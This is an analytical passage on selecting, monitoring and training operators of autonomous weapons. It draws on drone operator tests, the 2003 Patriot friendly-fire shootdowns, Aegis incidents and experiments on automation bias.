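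More surprisingly, spatial orientation and mental rotation fell below the threshold for drone operators, although spatial ability was the best predictor of performance with automation in Brady and colleagues' meta-analysis. Spatial orientation also scored 4.6 out of 5 in another military study, *Selection of UAS personnel (SUPer) phase I report* (Williams, Carretta and colleagues, 2014). Five members of the research team gave those ratings, whereas Pagan and colleagues used experts on the operator's job. Practitioners may undervalue an ability that they use without noticing. Spatial ability also has a long history in pilot selection, which may lead researchers to overvalue it.

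Test results from Norway are better evidence than either set of opinions. *Selection of Norwegian police drone operators* (2023) describes 129 police officers who applied for a drone course, took five mental tests and flew a simulated drone. Only spatial orientation and the ability to pick out relevant shapes among distractors independently predicted how well they flew. This supports testing spatial ability, at least for people who steer a drone by hand.

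The Norwegian study also tested sustained attention, using a 28-minute computer version of Mackworth's dial. Scores did not predict performance, but alertness may still matter for weapon supervisors. The researchers scored the test by how fast people reacted to the double steps they noticed, not by how many they missed. The test also had 100 double steps, one every 17 seconds on average, while a supervisor may wait many shifts for a machine error.

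### The US Navy's own test

The US Navy used to staff its larger drones with qualified pilots in temporary postings. Training one pilot costs over a million dollars, according to Naval Today's *US Navy improving methods of recruiting UAV operators*, and the service had no test for choosing drone operators directly. In May 2014 the Office of Naval Research began a four-year programme to improve the selection, training and equipment of drone operators. The selection part was called Selection for UAS (unmanned aircraft system) Personnel, or SUPer.

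Williams and colleagues drew on nine earlier studies of drone crews, rated 115 characteristics, and found that 78 were at least moderately important. Existing military tests measured 57 of the 78. The highest rating, 4.8, went to the ability to prioritize tasks and reorder them when circumstances change. The Air Force had a multitasking test, but it treated all tasks as equally important. The team suggested changing how many points each task was worth during the test, so that candidates would have to notice the change and shift their attention.

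Several of the remaining gaps matter for weapon supervisors. No existing test adequately measured vigilance, which the team rated at 4.4. The team left situation awareness off the list, despite its high ratings in earlier studies, because it is hard to measure and usually develops with training. They rated judgment, which they defined partly as avoiding bias in decisions, at 4.2, and it had no test of its own. They expected little benefit from creating one because existing tests measured general mental ability well.

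That may be reasonable for flying a drone, but it is doubtful for supervising a weapon. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment suggests that a test of how well people solve problems unaided can miss differences in how they handle wrong advice. The nine earlier studies listed more than a hundred characteristics between them, but none was the ability to judge when to trust a machine's output.

The prototype tests covered mathematics, spatial orientation, cockpit dials and critical thinking, according to Naval Today. In one task, candidates studied a computer map with prominent landmarks, then had to remember where objects were on a larger, less detailed map. They also flew simulated drone missions and completed personality tests, partly to see whether they would cope with the work. The Office of Naval Research noted that drone pilots often spend 12-hour shifts at a control station in an isolated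 command centre. At that stage the tests took about four hours.

The project finished in 2018. Mudersbach (2018), in *Optimizing personnel selection, Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, reports that more than 1,500 people, including recruits, flight students, drone trainees and working operators, took parts of the prototype test. The completed version takes just over an hour and went to the Naval Aerospace Medical Institute, which was to administer it. Mudersbach lists five subjects that the test covers: memory, spatial ability, mathematics, technical knowledge and perceptual speed (how fast someone can compare details). The list doesn't include vigilance or personality, although the experts had rated both highly.

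Scores were "reliably and significantly related" to how well trainees did in drone training and whether they finished it. But even a weak relationship can be statistically significant in a sample this large, and the announcement doesn't give the correlation. It therefore can't show whether the new test works better than the Air Force's.

The Office of Naval Research also paid for StealthAdapt, a video game that combines players' performance with their answers to questions about personality and life history. More than 400 volunteers tried it, according to Aerospace Testing International's *US Navy to recruit drone operators using video game*. Its developers intended it to work alone or as part of a larger process such as SUPer.

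### Who gets in today

The U.S. Navy now recruits some drone operators directly as warrant officers, a rank for technical specialists. These Air Vehicle Pilots will operate the MQ-25, a carrier-based drone designed to refuel other aircraft. Under the Navy's entry standards, *Program Authorization 106A* (2025), applicants must be American citizens and at least 18 years old. The Navy looks for them mainly among civilians and enlisted sailors rather than qualified pilots.

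According to Navy Cyberspace, an unofficial website, applicants need at least a two-year college degree and a SUPer score of 96. The Navy is supposed to accept people with the minimum score only when recruiting is difficult or in exceptional cases. The website uses an older title for the post, Aerial Vehicle Operator, so its figures may be out of date. It is also hard to judge how selective a minimum of 96 is without knowing how applicants usually score.

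The programme is small. At its start, the U.S. Navy planned to build a group of about 450 people over six to ten years, or roughly 45 to 75 a year. Those the Navy accepts still go through basic flight training before they learn to operate the MQ-25, although Pagan and colleagues had doubted that drone operators need all the physical flying skills that pilots learn.

The operator of a refuelling drone may supervise a highly automated aircraft, but doesn't have to decide within seconds whether software has mistaken an airliner for a missile. The other tests weren't checked against that kind of decision either. The Air Force and the Navy compared scores with training results, and the Norwegian researchers compared them with simulated flying. Neither measure shows how often the people selected would catch a wrong target recommendation.

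Carretta expected the requirements to change as drones became more autonomous. Manual control would matter less, and an operator supervising several aircraft or a swarm would need more advanced mental abilities. He recommended that armed forces keep re-examining what they select for as the technology changes. For people who supervise autonomous weapons, this would mean starting with a new job analysis.

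### Monitoring operators on duty

A selection test measures people once, usually when they are rested and trying to impress. It can't show whether an operator is exhausted during a night shift two years later, so some researchers propose to keep assessing operators while they work. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the idea for STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that develops drone swarms for military and emergency use.

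Electrodes on the scalp record the operator's brain activity, and other sensors record heart rate, breathing and eye movements. Software uses these signals to estimate how tired or overloaded the operator is. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system takes over some of the work, then returns it when the operator seems to have recovered. Researchers call this adaptive autonomy. According to Longo, studies in aviation and robotics suggest that it can help prevent overload and fatigue.

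Longo writes mainly about disaster response, where the swarm might take over mapping or navigation. With a weapon, the same mechanism could move an overloaded operator from in the loop to on the loop, so the weapon could fire without approval just when the operator was least able to stop it. A safer design could call in a second operator or narrow the range of targets the weapon may attack. Pausing the weapon would also work for a drone searching for vehicles, but not for an air defence battery with a missile approaching.

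False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the software recognises 90 per cent of those minutes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9 minutes correctly and about 24 wrongly, so most of the changes in autonomy will be unnecessary. Longo warns that operators may not understand why the system changes its behaviour, which could make them rely on it too much or lose track of the situation. If the system also takes over the difficult cases, operators lose the practice that develops their judgment.

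He answers that operators must be able to see when and why autonomy changes, and to contest or override the change. This would help with false alarms but is less convincing when the software is right, because an overloaded operator has little attention for an explanation and may be a poor judge of their own condition.

Data collected to protect operators by detecting fatigue could also harm them, because it may later influence promotions, discipline or decisions about who is fit for duty. Longo calls for clear rules on consent and on how organisations may use the data. He also recognises that consent means little in a hierarchy, where a soldier can hardly refuse a sensor that a commander wants them to wear. Technical limits would protect operators better than a consent form. For instance, the system could use the signals immediately and keep no personal record. But investigators of a mistaken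 attack would want that record to find out whether the operator was too tired to intervene. A manufacturer or commander could also use it to blame the operator for a failure that began elsewhere.

Longo also points out that software trained on other people's signals may misread those of neurodivergent operators, such as people with autism or ADHD, as signs of stress or inattention. It might then reduce their role, trigger closer supervision or lead a superior to declare them unfit. In the example above, if the software wrongly flagged 15 per cent of an operator's normal minutes instead of 5, the operator would lose work for about 70 minutes a shift.

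Eye-tracking software would probably have rated the second-best participant in Cummings and colleagues' experiment a poor supervisor, because he was often distracted. Developers could reduce this kind of error by comparing an operator's signals with that operator's own normal signals instead of a general average. They could also check the software's ratings against how many planted wrong recommendations the operator catches in training.

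## What operators must be taught: lessons from the Patriot missile system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The crews had completed their training, but investigators criticised what it had taught them.

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army has used since the early 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and an operator in the loop authorises each shot. In automatic mode, the operator is only on the loop, and Patriot is an autonomous weapon. Its lessons therefore apply to such weapons more directly than those from most studies of drone crews. However, Patriot's software classified objects by criteria that people had written, such as flight path, whereas many newer weapons use a model trained on examples.

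### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened to the second one.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent a query through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system in which friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply, but no reply came. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

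The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board of inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could query aircraft in an encrypted code, but it lacked the settings for a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

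The board writes that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, but doesn't name the firing mode. The crew decided on the launch themselves, which points to semi-automatic mode, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that a person confirmed the shot in some of the Patriot errors. Having a human in the loop did not stop the crew from shooting down the Tornado. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising missiles in general but not false alarms. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

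American investigators were more lenient, blaming the IFF failure and finding no negligence by the crew (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The two findings are compatible, because a crew can correctly follow poor training.

### The Navy F-18

The most detailed public account of the second shootdown comes from Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the two cases. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April this led to the following sequence:

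1. The system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
2. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for a shot.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
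4. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker. The seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Standby was supposed to be a safeguard, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, they fired when they were ordered only to prepare.

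Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in its official inquiry. According to the inquiry's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the F-18 itself for a missile and alerted the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery was its target. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command post ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the summary doesn't say which ones.

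Both accounts include a wrong track on the screen and an order from the command post before the launch. They disagree about whether the jet or interference caused the track, and whether the command post meant its order as an order to fire. Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), is closer to the official version because it says the system misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. But an article in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that crews saw missile tracks that sometimes didn't exist. The official summary may have called the order an order to fire because it led to the launch. The story of the misunderstood order is plausible and explains the launch well, but it rests on Hawley's word.

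The two versions point to different lessons. In Hawley's version, the director needed to know what the order would do in the current mode. In the official version, the crews needed to ask whether several reports of a missile were independent, since radars that make the same kind of error can agree and still be wrong.

### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the laboratory how a crew could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed experts and watched crews train. They traced the errors mainly to decisions that others had made years earlier.

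According to the 2007 report, designers automated most of the engagement and left the remaining tasks to the operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident, despite unconfirmed stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave each operator less training, and it often put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to keep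 track of aircraft.

The Army board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgment. It called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Units focused on certifying crews for duty, and the test of readiness was whether crews could carry out the drills. A trainee could therefore pass every task in order and still not understand how to fight an air battle. Hawley calls such operators brittle, the word engineers use for software that fails in unusual situations.

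Unquestioning trust was especially dangerous because enemy missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

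Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". The Tornado case fits this description well, because the computer needed the crew's permission but the crew had learned to give it. The F-18 case also fits, at least in Hawley's version, since the computer would have fired at the false track even sooner if the launchers had been ready from the start.

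Hawley no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job, so a commander can't use the claim to tell which crews are really supervising. Planting wrong recommendations, as in a selection test, would give a clearer answer. If a crew approves them as often as correct ones, its approval adds no protection.

Hawley was not a neutral investigator, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system too readily.

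### The training that the laboratory proposed

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe what better training would contain. They based their proposals on earlier research and on what they saw at Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence base in Texas, but did not test the whole programme on Patriot crews.

Training should begin with a job analysis that breaks the work into smaller and smaller skills until it reaches ones the trainees already have. Analysts must study how crews use the weapon now. The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft but later used it mainly against ballistic missiles, so adding a few items to the old task list would not be enough. An operator's decisions also have no fixed order, and two people can reach the same correct decision by different routes. Examiners therefore can't judge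 these decisions by checking and timing each step, as they would when a crew sets up a launcher.

Trainees then practise in simulated engagements that each require decisions the job analysis identified as critical. An expert watches and explains afterwards why each decision was right or wrong. Without the explanation, a trainee who refuses a bad shot by luck learns little. Hawley and colleagues saw too little of this coaching in Army units, where crews often played through a scenario without close supervision. They also warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses, because trainees recognise it and start to game it.

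It is unclear whether beginners can learn all this on a highly automated system, where they see only finished symbols. The laboratory left open whether trainees should start with less automation. If they should, the training simulator needs a way to turn the automation off.

Operators must also learn how often the system makes mistakes, why, and in which situations. A Patriot operator might rely on the software for an object falling steeply from a great height, but check it more carefully when something descends towards a friendly airfield. Developers would have to test the system to its limits and tell crews where it failed, so that trainees could practise in those situations. The laboratory cites evidence that people manage imperfect automation better after a specific warning about its faults, but it doubts that even well-prepared operators can always tell when to trust the machine. This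 is harder with a weapon that uses a trained model, because its developers may not know all its weaknesses and retraining can change them.

Some errors in training should come without warning. The Defense Science Board supported this idea when it called for "unbriefed surprises." Crews need many kinds of surprise, including some that make them fail. If a simulator only repeated the 2003 errors, crews would soon treat them as one more drill. According to the laboratory, the Army's step-by-step approach often protected trainees from mistakes they would have learned from.

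Crews also need to train together. The tactical director and the batteries did not share an understanding of what the order about the launchers would do. Hawley and colleagues recommend methods like those airlines use to teach crews to coordinate and catch each other's errors. A subordinate could learn to point out that an order will cause a launch, or to ask whether a second report comes from a separate radar. Individuals should master their own work first, then train as a crew, and then with other units. This works only if the Army keeps crews together long enough.

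The programme aims to take operators from routine to adaptive expertise. Routine expertise is skill in normal operations, when the equipment works and the situation is clear. Adaptive expertise is the ability to handle situations that drills did not cover. It depends on routine skill, because an operator who still has to search for the right control has little attention left to question whether a symbol on the display is correct. Drills help build routine skill, but crews who are good at them easily believe that they are ready for combat. Hawley and colleagues cite a warning that most crews could become adaptive but most will not. They blame poor instruction, weak motivation and far too little time for training.

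### A drill and an exercise

Suppose a Patriot battery is guarding an airfield in automatic mode, with its launchers on standby. The screen shows a symbol for a hostile missile 30 kilometres away, moving at 250 metres a second. The crew has about a minute before it is too late to intercept.

In a drill, the crew reads out the classification, sends an IFF query and gets no reply. They report to the battalion, which orders the crew to bring a launcher to ready, and the battery fires. The instructor checks off the steps, notes a time of 40 seconds and passes the crew.

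The exercise starts with the same symbol and the same silence, but the flight schedule lists two friendly aircraft due back and only one is on the screen. A neighbouring battery also reports a missile, but it is only repeating the track it received over the data link. After 20 seconds the battalion orders the launchers to ready. A crew that follows the drill exactly will shoot down a friendly aircraft.

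A better crew notices the missing aircraft and asks whether the neighbour's own radar can see the object. They tell the battalion that a launcher will fire as soon as it is ready, then switch to semi-automatic mode before obeying the order. They can still fire, but the computer can't fire without them. At 45 seconds the object slows and turns towards the runway, and they hold fire.

The next day the exercise starts the same way, but both friendly aircraft have already landed. This time the object is a missile, so it keeps its speed and course, and a crew that checks for more than a minute loses the runway. Without this second version, trainees might learn to veto every doubtful shot, replacing automation bias with algorithm aversion.

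Afterwards the instructor asks each crew member what they believed at 20 seconds and what would have changed their mind. A crew can pass with any response that meets the deadline and leaves the decision to a person, such as changing the mode or keeping the launchers on standby until another radar confirms the track.

### The Navy's Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against missiles and aircraft and, like Patriot, can fire automatically. Kahn and colleagues, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification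 friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be faulty.

The contrast is weaker than it appears, because the same manual tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they get no correct IFF reply. An Aegis crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado too.

The manual also appeared three years after the worst Aegis error, so it can't show how the crew involved had trained. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had heard warnings of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

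Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against the automation. The events they describe fit another explanation at least as well: the crew expected an attack and misread the data, without particularly distrusting Aegis. If the crew rejected correct data because they distrusted the machine, they needed to learn how reliable it was. But if stress and expectation led them to misread the screen, they needed practice in looking for evidence against their first impression. In that case, telling them to trust Aegis more would have done little good, because they already believed they were describing what it showed.

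After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than ten years researching training. It concluded that Aegis crews needed adaptive decision-making and had to train as teams. The Army laboratory later recommended both for Patriot crews.

### Training, design and organisation

Comparing the Army and the Navy can't isolate the effect of training, because they differ in many other ways. For example, Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions separately, so the system can identify aircraft automatically while people still decide whether to fire. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. An Aegis ship also assigns several people to a task that a small Patriot crew has to do largely on its own.

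Training had a limited role in the Patriot cases, according to the inquiries. The British board identified eight groups of contributing factors, only one of which included training, along with firing doctrine. The Defense Science Board listed the failures of IFF first, poor data sharing between air defence systems second, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating third, including the displays, the software and the habit of trusting it. The British board concluded that a correct IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, but that waiting would only probably have prevented it.

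Better training could still have helped the crew deal with the failed equipment. Exercises had already shown that IFF performed badly, so instructors could have taught crews not to treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy. The F-18 case, as Hawley tells it, is a better argument for changing the design. If the software had required confirmation before a launcher became ready in automatic mode, the crew would not have had to remember the mode during an engagement.

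Hawley also blames the organisation. He contrasts Patriot units with nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. These organisations investigate near misses and let the most knowledgeable person decide, regardless of rank. One air traffic manager told the laboratory that 99.9 per cent reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day. An organisation with that attitude might have looked into the reported near misses of 1991. That attitude is hard to teach to an individual operator if the unit rewards fast drills.

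### What the Army changed

The first response came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave crews too little time to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, according to Hawley.

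The Army also changed its procedures and training. It accepted that the system could be wrong and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and showed operators how to query the system about its classifications.

Hawley thought in 2017 that the most important problems remained. The Army had not substantially lengthened the training and had mostly added new material to old courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. This would be expected if crews had learned to recognise the old surprises but were no better at adapting to new ones. But Hawley gives no error rates, so it is unclear from his account whether such mistakes had become less common.

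### A shootdown in 2024

More recent evidence comes from Aegis. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

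The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes failures much like those of 2003. The ship's IFF worked only intermittently, partly because of a software problem that also affected other ships, and its data link kept failing. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was down, so they were in no position to treat a missing reply with caution, even if their training had taught them to.

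The crew also had little practice with the ships and aircraft around them. The Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's mission. Crew members skipped steps that should have prevented the launch, and nobody acted on calls to cease fire. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, but that action at several levels could have prevented it.

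The Navy, which favours human judgment, thus made much the same error as the Patriot crews, with equipment that was failing in similar ways. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Because it is doing both at once, a fall in such errors would not show how much the training had helped.

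## Whether training reduces misplaced trust in machines

Experiments can isolate the effect of training more clearly than the Army's and the Navy's records can. Some compare trainees who see a machine fail with trainees who are only told that it might. The most recent evidence compares future army officers with civilians.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. The civilian respondents came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 2026 study used the 702 who had attended university and were no older than 25.

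Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Part of the picture was hidden, and in the five harder rounds one feature was missing altogether. In most rounds a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

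A participant who switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one has relied on the AI too much, which is automation bias. Someone who keeps a wrong answer despite the AI's correct advice may be showing algorithm aversion, or may feel confident in their own answer. The researchers counted both errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

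| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

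The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians). The unadjusted rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they include rounds where the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The switching rates are less certain because the paper's summary tables give different figures, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, without explanation. The cadets switched less often in both sets of figures.

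The results for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal rates, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, and the advice was correct in only about half of them, or about 258. The 229 rejections reported would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations, so the count probably includes rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

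If first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, then I estimate roughly that, among people whose first answer was wrong, cadets rejected correct advice about half the time and civilians about 80% of the time. The cadets may therefore have been better at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice. The original data would show whether this is right.

### Does education explain the difference?

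West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this makes them better judges of a machine's advice, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One (2026) was less careful, reporting that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical. The academy chose the cadets, so the training wasn't randomly assigned, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers point out that recognising an aircraft is no harder or easier than it was in 2022, but people's attitudes to advice from an AI may have changed.

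The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend a first answer. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but each score comes from only five rounds. Someone who guesses throughout will get at least four right about 19 per cent of the time, so the adjustment can't fully separate skill from luck.

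Learning about AI does not appear to explain the difference. Once the analysis separated cadets from civilians, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in AI detectably predicted how often participants followed wrong advice. The cadets were also about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst as for an AI. This looks more like general confidence in their own answers than a specific understanding of machines.

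One result does support the education account. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for the other adviser, while civilians switched about equally often for both. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were trusting a label. An operator with the same habit relies on whoever certifies the weapon to report its testing honestly.

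The nine-country study suggests why a little education might do harm. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to the right level. Their results followed this pattern, which might also explain why the West Point analysis found no effect of knowledge, since it fitted a straight line. If the pattern is causal, a one-day introduction to AI could move recruits from aversion to automation bias. But the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't teach anyone. It also provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

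The findings apply only partly to weapon supervisors. Advice that is wrong half the time is very different from a system that errs once in 200 cases. The cadets faced no danger, and no one was waiting for their answer. They also had to give a final answer in every round, whereas an operator on the loop accepts a wrong target by doing nothing.

A better test would randomly assign half of a class to take the AI lessons before the survey and the other half to take them afterwards. Any difference between the halves would then be very unlikely to come from the stable abilities that selection tests measure.

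### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology assigned training at random. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The aid could miss a fault or misdiagnose it. Participants could detect both kinds of failure by checking the tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which opened with a mouse click.

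Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned all their trainees that the aid was fallible, then let half of them experience wrong diagnoses during training. That half checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. But Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey point out in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that these trainees did not watch the system more closely for faults the aid might have missed when it was silent.

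The second experiment reversed the training. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other, which received only a warning. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth. That fault was overlooked by 80 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the group that had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, so the warned group had learned about as much from one real failure as the other group had from training.

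At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of participants followed it, with almost equal proportions in both groups. Training on missed faults had greatly reduced errors of omission but had not reduced errors of commission. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. With only 23 participants, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference at the first missed fault was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

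An exercise in which a weapon's software labels an airliner as a missile may therefore not help operators notice a drone that the software never detects.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports another, larger experiment on errors of commission. The researchers trained 88 engineering students, admitted only those who passed a test, and warned them to check every diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed the advice (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session (4.5 per cent). Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly over many correct diagnoses.

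Both groups checked most of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, but an early failure made them slightly more careful. They checked 97.4 per cent on average after one and 92.0 per cent without one. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had not checked everything. The other five had opened every reading they needed and still agreed with the aid, four of them apparently without taking in what they saw. Those four would have needed an instructor to ask them what the readings meant, as in the debriefing after a good Patriot exercise, rather than a longer checklist.

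*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that experts show it too. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since two students made the error even after an early failure. The review's conclusion is too pessimistic if it means training is useless.

These experiments do not show how long the benefit lasts. In the 88-student experiment, the early failure came at most about two hours before the final one, but a weapon operator may wait months for the next error. The experiments also did not test whether participants became too suspicious of correct advice when the delay from checking it could do harm. Participants had time to examine every reading, but a missile crew that does so may lose the runway.

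### Evidence from serving soldiers

*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, is the largest recent military study. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, and its results seem to contradict the fear of automation bias. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

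The study compares trust in software with trust in people, but does not test whether either deserves it. Suppose 70 per cent of soldiers approve a wrong recommendation when it comes from an officer, and 60 per cent when it comes from a machine. The machine has less influence, but most soldiers still approve a bad strike on its advice. To detect automation bias, the experimenters would need recommendations that participants could recognise as wrong.

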